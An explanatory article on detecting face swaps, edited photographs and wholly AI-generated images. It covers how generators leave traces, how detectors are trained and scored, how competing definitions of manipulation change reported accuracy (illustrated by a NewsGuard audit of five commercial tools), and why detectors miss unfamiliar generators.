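# Detecting manipulated and AI-generated images: face swaps, background edits and synthetic art as a classification task

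## The kinds of fake image and what a detector returns

Fake-image detection is the task of deciding, from an image alone, whether it is what it appears to be, such as an unaltered photograph or a painting by a human. A detector is a program that takes an image and returns either a number, called the fake score, or a verdict such as "authentic" or "manipulated". The verdict has only two values, but fakes are made in very different ways, ranging from photographs in which only a few pixels were changed to images made entirely without a camera.

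### Where the pixels come from

The table sorts images by whether their pixels came from a camera, a person or a generative model (a program trained on a large collection of pictures to produce new ones).

| Kind of image | Everyday example | Origin of the pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Camera photograph | A phone picture of a birthday party | Camera, with the phone's own processing |
| Splice | A cousin cut out of one holiday photograph and pasted into another | Two cameras, plus a person's retouching along the edge |
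| Face swap | The party picture with an actor's face on a guest's body | Model or second photograph for the face, camera for the rest |
| Inpainted photograph | A beach picture with a stranger removed and sand filled in | Model inside the marked region, camera outside it |
| Replaced background | A chair photographed in a garage, shown in a sunlit living room | Camera for the chair, model or second photograph for the room |
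| Instruction-based edit | A street photograph after the request "make it winter" | Often the model throughout, following the layout of the photograph |
| Wholly generated image | A realistic café that does not exist, made from a text prompt | Model |
| Human digital art | A dragon painted on a tablet | Person, through drawing software |
| AI-generated art | A watercolor-style dragon made from a text prompt | Model |

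Some of these kinds overlap. If a seller asks in words for a new living room behind the chair, the result is both a replaced background and an instruction-based edit. Knowing which software was used does not identify the kind either, since current tools do several of these jobs. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared two such tools in four tests, ranging from pure generation to composites of several reference pictures.

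The word "authentic" also means different things in different rows of the table. For a photograph, it means that nobody changed what the camera recorded, although researchers disagree about how much retouching that allows. For a digital painting, it can only mean that a person made it. A model generates art and a wholly synthetic image of a café in the same way, but a detector has to distinguish the art from paintings and the café image from photographs.

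### How a model makes an image

Much of the research on detection concerns two designs. The older is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two neural networks train against each other. A generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. A discriminator $D$ takes an image $x$ and outputs a probability $D(x)$ that it came from the collection of real images. The objective, as Mahara and Rishe (2025) give it in *Methods and Trends in Detecting Generated Images*, is

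$$\min_{G} \max_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(z))\right)\right].$$

Training adjusts the discriminator to increase this sum, which is large when real images get values near 1 and generated images get values near 0. It adjusts the generator to decrease the sum. Only the second term depends on the generator, so the generator improves by producing images that the discriminator scores as real.

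A GAN builds a large image in stages. StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020, starts from a 4 by 4 grid of points and doubles the grid's width and height eight times to reach 1024 by 1024 pixels. Each doubling, called upsampling, adds three new points for every old one. The network computes the new points from their neighbors, using the same small set of weights everywhere in the image. That repetition can leave faint regular patterns, different from those that a camera's sensor and processing leave.

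Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate images in a compressed form. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a code and a decoder expands the code back into pixels. In the original Stable Diffusion, a color image of 512 by 512 pixels, or 786,432 numbers, becomes a code of 16,384 numbers. Developers add random noise to the codes of real images and train another network to predict that noise. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise and subtracts part of the noise the network predicts, repeating this over tens of steps while the text prompt guides each prediction. The decoder then upsamples the finished code into pixels.

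Compressing an image by a factor of 48 loses fine detail, which the decoder replaces with plausible detail. Encoding and decoding a photograph with the autoencoder therefore changes every pixel slightly, even if nobody edits it. An inpainting tool that encodes the whole beach photograph, repaints the stranger and decodes the result also alters the sky, unless it pastes the original pixels back afterwards.

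### From labeled images to a verdict

Most detectors are classifiers. To build one, a developer collects images whose origin is known and labels each of them, 1 for fake and 0 for authentic. The images go into a neural network that turns their pixel values, through many layers of arithmetic, into a single fake score $s$ between 0 and 1. At the start of training these scores mean nothing. A loss function measures how wrong each one is, and the usual choice is the binary cross-entropy

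$$L = -\left[\,y \log s + (1-y)\log(1-s)\,\right],$$

where $y$ is the label. A fake with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and the same fake with a score of 0.1 adds about 2.30. After each batch of images the training program shifts the network's weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and it does this many thousands of times. The developer then picks a threshold, often 0.5, and the detector calls every image above it fake.

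This procedure doesn't specify which difference between the photographs and the fakes the network should use. If the fakes in the collection happen to be sharper, the network can lower its loss just as well by detecting sharpness as by detecting real traces of forgery.

Suppose a tester now runs 200 new images through the finished detector, 50 of them fake and 150 authentic.

| | Detector answers "fake" | Detector answers "authentic" | Total |
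|---|---|---|---|
| Fake images | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Authentic images | 15 | 135 | 150 |

Recall is the share of fakes that the detector calls fake, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of authentic images that it calls fake, here 15 of 150, or 10%. Plain accuracy would be 175 of 200, or 87.5%, which sounds good until one notices that a program answering "authentic" every time would reach 75%. Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the accuracy on fakes (80%) and the accuracy on authentic images (90%), which gives 85%. The program that always answers "authentic" gets 50%, the same as guessing. (What a single "fake" verdict is worth also depends on how rare fakes are among the images that people check.)

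All these figures change with the threshold. A higher threshold would wrongly flag fewer than 15 authentic images but miss more fakes. AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a chosen threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen authentic image. The 200 images form 50 × 150 = 7,500 such pairs, and if the fake scores higher in 6,900 of them, the AUC is 0.92, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

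A detector with a high AUC can still give useless verdicts. This can happen under generator shift, when people start using an image generator that the detector wasn't trained on. If every new fake scores 0.3 and every authentic image scores 0.1, the ranking is perfect and the AUC is 1. But if the threshold is still 0.5, recall is zero because every fake scores below it.

Some detectors also perform localization, marking the pixels that were altered. One method scores small patches of the image separately and assembles the scores into a heat map, an approach that Mahara and Rishe trace to 2020 work on GAN images. Testers compare the result with the mask, a map of the pixels that the edit changed. For the beach photograph, localization is far more informative than a verdict because it shows where on the sand the stranger stood. For a wholly generated image, the mask covers everything, so localization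 adds nothing.

### Two research lines with one pair of labels

Research on manipulated faces and research on generated images developed separately. In 2019 Andreas Rössler and colleagues released FaceForensics++, which contains about a thousand real online videos and versions of them altered by four methods, two that swap faces and two that transfer expressions. The detectors the team tested judged single frames, and their basic task was to classify each frame as real or fake.

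A year later, Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues applied the same two-way classification to images generated entirely by a network. They trained a standard 50-layer network on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single GAN called ProGAN, and blurred or compressed some of them during training to make the detector more robust. Mahara and Rishe report in their survey that it then recognized images from several generators absent from its training data, including StyleGAN and BigGAN. Those were all GANs, so they do not credit the method with passing a test across different families of generator. The two lines of research remain separate. Mahara and Rishe, for example, cover only fully synthesized images and leave partial edits to other reviews. "Fake" may therefore mean a real frame with a new face in one line of research and a fully generated image in the other.

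### How well people do unaided

People turn to detectors because their own judgment is unreliable, and on some images hardly better than chance. US adults identified AI-generated images from early versions of Midjourney, a commercial text-to-image service, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, Das found a rate of only 54% in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a study by the research group Epoch AI. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) also reports 54%, from an experiment in which 165 users sorted images in rounds of 20 and barely improved with practice. The researchers chose the 120 images for their difficulty, so that result describes hard cases.

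Newer generators do not always produce faces that are harder to spot as fake. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) assigned each of 524 online participants to one of five generators. Participants judged ten single images as real or fake and picked the real face in ten side-by-side pairs. They then took a short lesson on visible flaws, covering either all five generators or only their assigned one, and repeated both tasks with new images. The table gives accuracy on single images before and after the lesson.

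| Generator | Type and year | General lesson | Lesson on that generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | GAN, 2020 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | GAN, 2021 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | GAN, 2023 | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Diffusion, 2024 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5's image generator | Multimodal model, 2025 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

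The oldest generator was the hardest to detect, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the kind of flaw each generator leaves. More than half of the Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 faces they inspected looked too perfect, which an untrained viewer notices at once. The flaws in StyleGAN faces are local, such as mismatched earrings or, in StyleGAN3, odd skin textures that become clear only under magnification.

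The choice of real photographs in the experiment may also explain part of the gap. They all came from Flickr-Faces-HQ, the collection on which StyleGAN's developers trained their public face models, so StyleGAN faces share their framing and snapshot quality, while the prompted portraits do not. But an older and much larger study points the same way. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analyzed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players of a Microsoft online quiz and found an overall success rate of 62%. According to TechSpot, GAN faces and inpainted photographs were the most convincing fakes in that quiz, and the GAN faces fooled about 55% of viewers, partly because they resembled low-quality snapshots.

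Untrained participants scored 75% and 82% on faces from a generator released in 2025, so 54% is unlikely to be a fixed property of recent models, although these results do not refute the Epoch AI figures. Scores depend on the subject of the picture and on which real photographs are set against it.

After the general lesson on what to look for, participants did worse on Stable Diffusion images than before, mainly because they called more real photographs fake, which raised their false-positive rate. Their recall was already above 90% and had little room to rise. Lessons on the specific generator caused no significant loss of this kind, and when 342 participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not dropped significantly. But to use such a lesson, a viewer has to know which generator to expect, and someone looking at a suspicious profile picture usually does not.

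In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), participants judged portraits one at a time, some real and the rest generated by ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that, for portraits from the same two generators, people correctly identified 84.7% of generated images (the recall) and 85.7% of real ones, a false-positive rate of 14.3%. General-purpose vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, are now more accurate than that. They are still less well calibrated than the young adults, meaning that their confidence tracks their chance of being right less closely.

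## Which changes count as manipulation

Before a developer can label a training image, someone has to decide which changes make an authentic photograph a fake. Three rules are in use, and many ordinary edits count as manipulation under one rule but not another.

The any-AI rule, the strictest, counts an image as fake if an AI model has processed any part of it. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test of detectors on images from everyday circulation, comes close to this rule. Its AI class includes wholly generated pictures, photographs with edited clothing, and a real view of a Mumbai road with a bus added. It also includes an AI reconstruction of low-resolution footage, with sharp faces and clothing that nobody could make out in the recording. Of 24 detector configurations, 23 classified this reconstruction as real.

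Under the meaning rule, an image is fake only if the change affects what a viewer would conclude from it. The most detailed written version of this rule is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which interpret Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, that article has required companies to mark and label certain AI-made content. The guidelines concern labels, but a detector's developer could draw the same distinctions. The guidelines list minor cropping, lightening, noise reduction, red-eye removal and the blurring of faces as edits that need no mark. Replacing a face needs a mark, as does removing or inserting a person if that changes the substance of the picture.

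The mostly-generated rule is the narrowest because it counts an image as fake only if a model produced all or almost all of it. Hive's *Image and Video Detection*, the documentation for a commercial detector, describes one model that determines whether an image is "entirely AI-generated" and another for face swaps.

### One photograph, six changes

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture of a demonstration outside an embassy, with a flag on the building and a man walking past at the edge of the crowd. The table lists six changes, each made separately to the original photo. The first uses an ordinary crop tool, and the other five use AI tools.

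| Change | Any-AI rule | Meaning rule | Mostly-generated rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop off some empty street | Authentic | Authentic | Authentic |
| Brighten the picture | Fake | Authentic | Authentic |
| Blur the background | Fake | Usually authentic | Authentic |
| Remove the passer-by | Fake | Disputed | Authentic |
| Change the flag | Fake | Fake | Authentic |
| Regenerate the whole scene | Fake | Fake | Fake |

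Under the any-AI rule, an image's label depends on the software used as much as on the result. A picture brightened with a slider that multiplies every pixel value by 1.2 still counts as authentic, because no AI was involved. A picture brightened with an AI enhancer counts as fake, even if it looks the same.

The meaning rule may give opposite labels to removing the passer-by and changing the flag, even though both edits could leave the same traces in the pixels. *Tell-Tale Watermarks for Explanatory Reasoning in Synthetic Media Forensics* (2025) sorts edits by technique into geometric changes, photometric changes (brightness, contrast, hue and saturation) and semantic changes, in which a model fills a region with new content. Both edits are semantic in that scheme.

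People who define manipulation as a change in meaning also disagree about which edits qualify. The Commission says that some edits, such as removing a passer-by, may be too minor to create a deep fake, but that substantial AI editing of the background in a journalistic image can mislead. World Press Photo's *What counts as manipulation*, the rules of a photojournalism contest, would exclude any picture from which a passer-by, a small object or a shadow had been removed. The contest also bans AI enlarging tools because they add information that the camera did not capture, whereas the Commission counts filling in pixels to fit a new aspect ratio as a standard edit.

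Whether an edit counts as manipulation also depends on context. The Commission accepts a real car in front of a generated landscape in an advertisement, as long as the ad doesn't mislead anyone about the car. The same background in a news report about where someone parked the car could be a deep fake. A detector that receives only the pixels can't distinguish these two uses.

The any-AI rule avoids this problem, but phone cameras create another. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud, Punnappurath and colleagues, 2026) describes cameras whose built-in processing invents detail as they take a picture, especially at high digital zoom or in low light. In one example, a zoomed photograph of a license plate shows an A where the plate had an R and an N where it had an M. Nobody edited that photograph, but it is fake under the any-AI rule and arguably under the meaning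 rule too. The paper proposes storing 180 KB of extra data in the image file so that a program can reconstruct the picture as it looked before the camera added the detail.

Keuper and Keuper (2025), in *Deepfakes*, conclude that the question should be whether someone altered an image with harmful intent, since it no longer makes sense to ask whether anyone altered it at all. They admit that this makes detection much harder, because intent is rarely visible in an image. They do not define an acceptable enhancement, and they seriously consider the possibility that no consistent definition exists.

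### NewsGuard's audit of five tools

People who upload pictures to a commercial detector usually don't know which rule the tool follows. In late April and early May 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how much this matters. For *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) collected 15 authentic images related to the US-Iran war from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth.

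They then made two altered versions of each. For the light edit, they asked an AI tool to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary parts of the background. For the significant edit, they asked it to change the image's meaning based on false claims from the war, such as a missile striking a ship, smoke over a nuclear facility or Iranian markings on a plane. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok each edited five of the 15 images, and the testers cropped the Gemini versions to remove the watermark. They ran all 45 images through the free or cheapest version of five tools and counted any score of 50% or more as "AI-generated".

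The table shows how many of the 15 images in each group the tools flagged. NewsGuard reports only percentages for the light edits, so those counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Tool | Authentic | Lightly edited | Significantly edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 (7%) | 13 (87%) | 15 (100%) |
| ZeroGPT | 3 (20%) | 12 (80%) | 14 (93%) |
| ScamAI | 6 (40%) | 14 (93%) | 12 (80%) |
| Hive | 0 | 4 (27%) | 9 (60%) or 11 (73%) |
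| Sightengine | 0 | 4 (27%) | 5 (33%) |

Hive has two values in the last column because NewsGuard's figures do not match. The article reports nine detected images and a rate of 73.33%, but nine of 15 is 60%, and 73.33% would be eleven images.

Across all five tools, 10 of the 75 verdicts on authentic images (13.33%) were false alarms. On 35 of the 45 images, at least one tool disagreed with the others. For example, when NewsGuard added the words "No Kings" to a photograph of an Iranian missile, three tools classified the result as AI-generated and two as real.

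Fifteen images per group is a small sample. A tool that wrongly flags 18% of such photographs would still flag none of 15 about one time in twenty, so the zeros for Hive and Sightengine don't show that their false-alarm rates are low. ScamAI's 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 68%. All the images concern one war, and every light edit used the same prompt. However, the spread on lightly edited images, from 27% to 93%, is too large to be explained by sampling error.

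### How the makers defend their rules

ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, defended something close to the any-AI rule. He told NewsGuard that the tool classifies a real image as manipulated if it detects an AI filter, because minor enhancements leave traces of AI editing just as major ones do. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, defended a version of the mostly-generated rule. He said the company's base model is meant to flag fully generated or heavily edited images, and more advanced models can flag lighter edits.

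Both defenses are coherent, and ScamAI's fits the 14 lightly edited images it flagged. Neither justifies false alarms on untouched photographs. ScamAI, ZeroGPT and AI or Not blamed those errors on technical causes such as low resolution, resizing and compression. ZeroGPT's chief executive added that pictures from conflict zones often have unusual lighting, high contrast and blur, which also appear in synthetic images.

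Sightengine's results fit its stated rule less well. It flagged four light edits and five significant ones, so its score hardly separated the two groups. This may be because an edit can change many pixels without changing the picture's meaning much. Instruction-based edits often redraw the whole picture, so even a request for better lighting can produce an image that looks lightly edited to a viewer but that a detector classifies as wholly generated.

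The written definitions are no clearer. The overview in Sightengine's *AI-Generated Image Detection* describes a model that determines whether an image was "entirely generated", but the FAQ defines the score as the confidence that AI "produced or edited" the image. Hive also describes its target as entirely generated images, but its list of recognizable sources includes two inpainting models. Hive recommends a threshold of 0.9, well above NewsGuard's 0.5, so at Hive's setting the tool would have caught no more of the significant edits than it did at NewsGuard's. Watermark checks can be ambiguous too, since a tool that finds a generator's hidden mark may report only that AI "made or edited" the image.

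### What the rule does to training data and accuracy

A detector learns which changes count as manipulation from the label $y$ in the loss function. If a developer labels lightly edited photographs 1, training rewards the network for responding to any trace of a generator. If the developer labels them 0, the network has to ignore those traces in lightly edited photographs but still use them to detect manipulated images.

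*GAMMA* (2025), a training method for detectors, puts inpainted, spliced and wholly generated images under one positive label. For some of the inpainted images, a model repaints a region using the text prompt that describes the original, so the content stays roughly the same. Those images would count as authentic under the meaning rule. The splices would count as authentic under the any-AI rule if the pieces came from real photographs, since cutting and pasting requires no AI.

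*Semantic Manipulation Localization* (2026) turns the meaning rule into a research task, which is to mark only the edited regions that change an image's meaning. Its model, TRACE, starts by looking for the parts of the image that carry meaning rather than for visual anomalies. This seems the right place to start if removing a passer-by and changing a flag leave the same traces. But the model still depends on the labelers' judgment of which edits matter.

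A developer can also leave the hard cases out. For *MIRAGE* (2025), a collection of images from social media and shopping sites, three experts looked at each image and had instructions to choose "Uncertain" unless they were highly confident. The final set contains 8,465 verified real and 3,094 verified AI-generated images. Its labels are more reliable as a result, but an accuracy measured on it says little about the disputed images. (Some researchers instead give partly edited images a third label.)

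Pooling different kinds of fakes under one label can also hide a detector's weakness on one kind. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) used "AI-generated or AI-edited" as the positive class and tested a publicly available detector on two sets, each with 100 fakes and 100 real images. The detector did better on the wholly generated fakes than on the partly edited ones, a gap that a single accuracy for all 400 images would have hidden. The two sets also differed in sources and file formats, which may explain part of the gap.

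NewsGuard's counts show how much reported accuracy depends on the rule. The next table gives each tool's balanced accuracy on the same 45 images, first under the any-AI rule, which counts the light edits as fakes, and then under the meaning rule, which counts them as authentic.

| Tool | Light edits count as fake | Light edits count as authentic |
|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 93% | 77% |
| ZeroGPT | 83% | 72% |
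| Hive | 72% or 75% | 73% or 80% |
| ScamAI | 73% | 57% |
| Sightengine | 65% | 60% |

ScamAI drops from the middle of the table to last place, not far above guessing. Hive is first or second under the meaning rule, depending on which of NewsGuard's two figures is correct. The audit might contain no fakes under a strict mostly-generated rule, in which case every flag would be a false alarm. AI or Not advertises 98.9% accuracy and ScamAI 95.3%, but a buyer can't interpret either number without knowing how the test images were labeled.

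The authentic class needs a definition too, but developers have mostly used whatever photographs were available. Keuper and Keuper examined 15 collections for training or testing detectors and found that eight took their real images from ImageNet, which dates from 2009, well before image enhancement became routine on phones. They also ran existing detectors on a few dozen unprocessed files from recent iPhones. One detector, which looks for regular patterns in an image's frequencies, classified all the well-lit pictures from an iPhone 13 mini as real, but only half of those showing the same scenes in poor light, when the phone does more processing. The 2020 detector by Wang and colleagues classified 96% of the iPhone pictures correctly on average, but it rarely labels images from newer generators as fake, and it caught only 7% of Stable Diffusion images in the same comparison. The test is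 too small to measure how common such failures are, but it suggests that some detectors classify images as real based on their resemblance to older photographs.

### Fake images and false claims

None of the three rules covers the caption. If someone posts an unaltered photograph of a flood in one country and says it was taken in another, a detector should classify the image as authentic, even though the post is false. A generated picture can also illustrate a true statement. Staging causes a similar problem, because World Press Photo counts arranging a scene to mislead as manipulation, but a camera records a staged scene just as faithfully as a real one.

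Checking a news picture involves more than detecting a fake. *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* (Chandrasekar, 2025) describes how the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven AI chatbots as fact-checkers by asking them for each picture's location, date and source, as well as whether it was real.

In *Fact or Fake*, Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues (2026) used two collections of images paired with text to test whether a detector helps with this larger task. In the first, MMFakeBench, most false items involve misleading text or a genuine picture in the wrong context. The second, DGM4, contains more visual manipulation, including face swaps and altered facial expressions.

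The team first ran five image-only detectors on both collections. It then built a fact-checking system around a language model that can search the web and analyze the image. The system gathers evidence about the text and the image separately. Two AI agents, one skeptical and one supportive, debate that evidence, and a third model issues the verdict. In a second version, the team added a detector's verdict and confidence to the evidence.

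The table gives F1 scores, which combine recall with the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct. A perfect system scores 1.

| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five detectors alone | 0.25–0.53 | 0.33–0.49 |
| Fact-checking with a detector | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Fact-checking without a detector | 0.81 | 0.55 |

Adding the detector made the system worse on both collections. On MMFakeBench, this was mostly because the detectors often correctly labeled genuine photographs with false captions as "real", and the system treated that label as support for the claim. Even a perfect detector could mislead a fact-checker in this way.

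On DGM4, the detectors also failed at detection itself. In one case, a detector confidently called a realistic face swap real, the system stopped examining the image early, and both agents cited the detector in the debate. The study doesn't show that image detection is useless to fact-checkers, because better detectors might have helped on DGM4, and a system that didn't count "no manipulation found" as evidence for the caption might have lost less on MMFakeBench.

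People can also cite a wrong verdict as evidence for a false claim. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to counter rumors that he had been killed. Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users cited the score as proof that he was dead. Blachez and colleagues confirmed from other pictures of the café that the video was authentic, and suspect that a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Even if AI did add that blur, a "fake" verdict under the any-AI rule would not show whether Netanyahu was in the café.

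### When the image is a work of art

A painting of a dragon isn't meant to record a real scene, so the meaning rule hardly applies to it. The Commission names dragons among the subjects too unrealistic to count as deep fakes. The company whose model generates such a picture must still mark it as AI-made in a machine-readable form, because that duty depends on how the picture was made, not on whether it could mislead anyone.

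For art, the question is whether a person made the image rather than whether it records a real scene, and this can reverse the label. An artist's collage of several photographs, or a portrait with an invented background, is a manipulated photograph but an authentic artwork. Both Hive and Sightengine train on an authentic class of "human-created" images that mixes photographs with art and memes. Their "not AI-generated" label therefore covers both an unaltered news photograph and a hand-painted dragon, though only the photograph is evidence of a real event.

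## Images generated whole and the traces they carry

When a model generates a whole image, a detector has to use differences from real photographs that run through the whole picture, because there is no edge between old and new content. Researchers have looked for these differences mainly in the regular patterns left by upsampling, the noise that remains after smoothing, the errors a generator makes when it copies the image, and the features that large vision models compute for other purposes.

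### Patterns from upsampling

The simplest way to upsample a row of pixels to twice its length is to copy each value. The brightness values 10, 14, 9 then become 10, 10, 14, 14, 9, 9. Subtracting each value from the next gives 0, 4, 0, −5, 0. Every other difference is zero because it is between a pixel and its copy. Camera images lack this pattern because the light from a scene doesn't arrive in identical pairs, though a camera's processing leaves regularities of its own.

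In a real generator, later layers mix neighboring values, which weakens the pattern but may not remove it. Suppose a layer replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's, repeating the end values where a neighbor is missing. The row becomes 10, 11, 13, 12.75, 10.25, 9, with differences of 1, 2, −0.25, −2.5 and −1.25. Ignoring signs, the steps within a former pair now average 0.83 and the steps between pairs average 2.25. A classifier can measure this difference across a million pixels, even though a person couldn't see it in the picture.

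Some detectors, such as NPR from 2024, give their classifier the relations between neighboring pixels directly. Others first compute a Fourier transform, which breaks the image into waves of different spacings. A pattern that repeats at regular intervals appears as a bright peak in the resulting spectrum. In *Decoupling Semantics and Fingerprints*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found vertical stripes in the average spectrum of ProGAN images and isolated spots in that of Stable Diffusion 1.4.

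They argue that different generators' patterns occupy mostly separate frequencies. If so, the difference between two generators' spectra should equal the sum of their separate departures from real images. Across eight pairs of generators, the correlation between the two averaged 0.874. The correlation would also be high if one generator's pattern were much stronger than the other's, so the test isn't conclusive. But to the extent that the patterns are separate, learning to recognize one generator's pattern doesn't help a detector recognize another's.

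Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, averaged the fine detail of 2,000 images from each of several generators. They saw a clear repeated pattern for two GANs, StarGAN and CycleGAN, but none for two diffusion models. Any periodic traces in those diffusion images were too faint or too irregular for this method to reveal.

### Residual noise

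Most of an image's pixel values reflect its subject, which reveals little about its origin. A program can remove much of the subject by smoothing the image and subtracting the smoothed version from the original. Developers can then train a classifier on the difference, called the residual. For example, in the row 10, 14, 9, a filter that replaces the middle value with the median of the three turns 14 into 10, leaving a residual of 4. A photograph's residual contains sensor noise and traces of the camera's processing, while a generated image's contains fine texture from the generator.

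The strongest patterns in the residual are often specific to one generator. Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, remove these patterns by "whitening" the residual, which means removing the correlations between neighboring values so that one value no longer helps to predict the next. A network trained on whitened residuals was 12.6% better on average at detecting images from unfamiliar generators than one trained on the original images. That comparison combines the effect of using residuals with the effect of whitening them, but it suggests that removing an easy clue can help a detector generalize.

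### Reconstruction error

DIRE, short for diffusion reconstruction error, is a 2023 method that uses a generator to test an image. As Mahara and Rishe describe it, a program adds noise to the image $x_0$ and then has a pretrained diffusion model remove the noise again, which produces a copy $x_0'$. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the two:

$$\text{DIRE}(x_0) = \lVert x_0 - x_0' \rVert_1 .$$

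One detection method uses a diffusion model to copy an image, then measures how far the copy differs from the original. If the pixels 10, 14, 9 become 11, 12, 9 in the copy, the error is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3. The method assumes that a diffusion model can copy diffusion-made images more accurately than photographs, which contain detail the model doesn't reproduce. A classifier trained on the errors of labeled images then uses the new image's error to classify it as a photograph or diffusion-made.

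The error also depends on more than an image's origin. A clear sky is easy to copy whether a camera or a model produced it. The method also works better for some generators than others. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) measured one reconstruction-based detector's AUC at 0.95 on images from the generator GLIDE, but only 0.70 on images from another diffusion model, ADM. A successor, *RED* (2026), reconstructs the image in several stages, from coarse to fine, and combines the evidence from each. It had the highest average accuracy of the detectors compared on six benchmarks.

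### Features from pretrained vision models

Ojha and colleagues also proposed a detector that doesn't need researchers to choose a trace. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million images with their captions. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture $x$ into a list of 768 numbers, its features $\phi(x)$. The team froze the encoder, so that training on fakes could not change it, and added a single layer:

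$$s = \sigma\left(w \cdot \phi(x) + b\right).$$

Here $w$ holds one weight per feature, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$, which together contain fewer than 800 numbers, so the classifier can't learn a specialized test for ProGAN's patterns and can only combine features that CLIP already computes.

The detector, which became known as UnivFD, was trained only on ProGAN fakes, as was the 2020 detector by Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues, but it was 23 percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar diffusion and autoregressive generators. (Autoregressive generators produce an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones.) A version with no trained layer, which gives each image the label of the most similar training image, beat the 2020 detector by 26 points. The approach failed with an encoder trained on ImageNet,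 a far smaller collection, so the scale of the pretraining seems to matter.

UnivFD's design is still useful, but detectors that pair it with newer encoders now score higher. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) put the same kind of layer on newer frozen encoders and trained it only on real photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. On GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators, the DINOv3 version reached 96.4%, compared with 85.2% for its predecessor DINOv2 and 81.7% for UnivFD.

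Zhou and colleagues attribute the jump to pretraining data from the web. Generated images became much more common online from 2023, so newer encoders probably saw many of them, some with captions describing them as AI-made. Proving this would require pretraining the same encoder with and without such images, a controlled experiment the team admits it didn't run.

If an encoder already represents the idea of "AI-generated", a detector may need few labeled fakes or none. *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) sets the classifier's starting weights from the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo", then adjusts them on labeled images. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) skips that training and derives a direction in feature space from pairs of descriptions that differ only in authenticity. It scores an image by how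 far the image's features lie along that direction. Its mean AUC over 24 test sets was 98.2%, although AUC doesn't show whether one threshold would work for all of them.

### Why detectors miss new generators

Ojha and colleagues tested the 2020 ProGAN-trained detector on generators it had not seen in training. The table shows the share of images it classified correctly.

| Generator | Authentic images | Fakes (recall) | Average |
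|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN (GAN) | 98.6% | 62.9% | 80.8% |
| GauGAN (GAN) | 99.4% | 59.1% | 79.3% |
| Latent diffusion | 99.6% | 3.1% | 51.3% |
| Guided diffusion | 99.1% | 4.7% | 51.9% |
| DALL-E (autoregressive) | 99.6% | 4.9% | 52.3% |

The detector averaged near 50% on the last three generators because it called almost everything authentic. It had been trained to separate ProGAN images from photographs, and it could lower its loss on that task by learning ProGAN's pattern without learning what photographs have in common. It therefore labels an image authentic when that pattern is absent, whether or not the image is a photograph.

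The researchers call this a "sink" class because the detector assigns anything unfamiliar to it. The detector's internal features gave further support, since ProGAN fakes formed a tight cluster while real photographs and diffusion images were mixed together in another.

The same thing happens to more recent detectors that rely on traces. Zhou and colleagues trained NPR on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on Chameleon, a collection of photorealistic fakes and photographs from the web. NPR classified 99.9% of the photographs correctly but recognized only 4.6% of the fakes. Detectors can miss fakes even when they come from a modified version of a known generator. *Where Detectors Fail* (Cao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version that users had fine-tuned for more realistic photographs. With identical prompts, random seeds and settings, most detectors did much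 worse on the fine-tuned version.

Detectors built on pretrained features can make the opposite mistake and label real photographs as fake. In the Chameleon test, a single layer on the older encoder MetaCLIP caught 91.4% of the fakes but accepted only 37.3% of the photographs as real. The sink effect therefore applies to detectors that learn a particular trace. A detector's average accuracy doesn't show which kind of mistake it makes.

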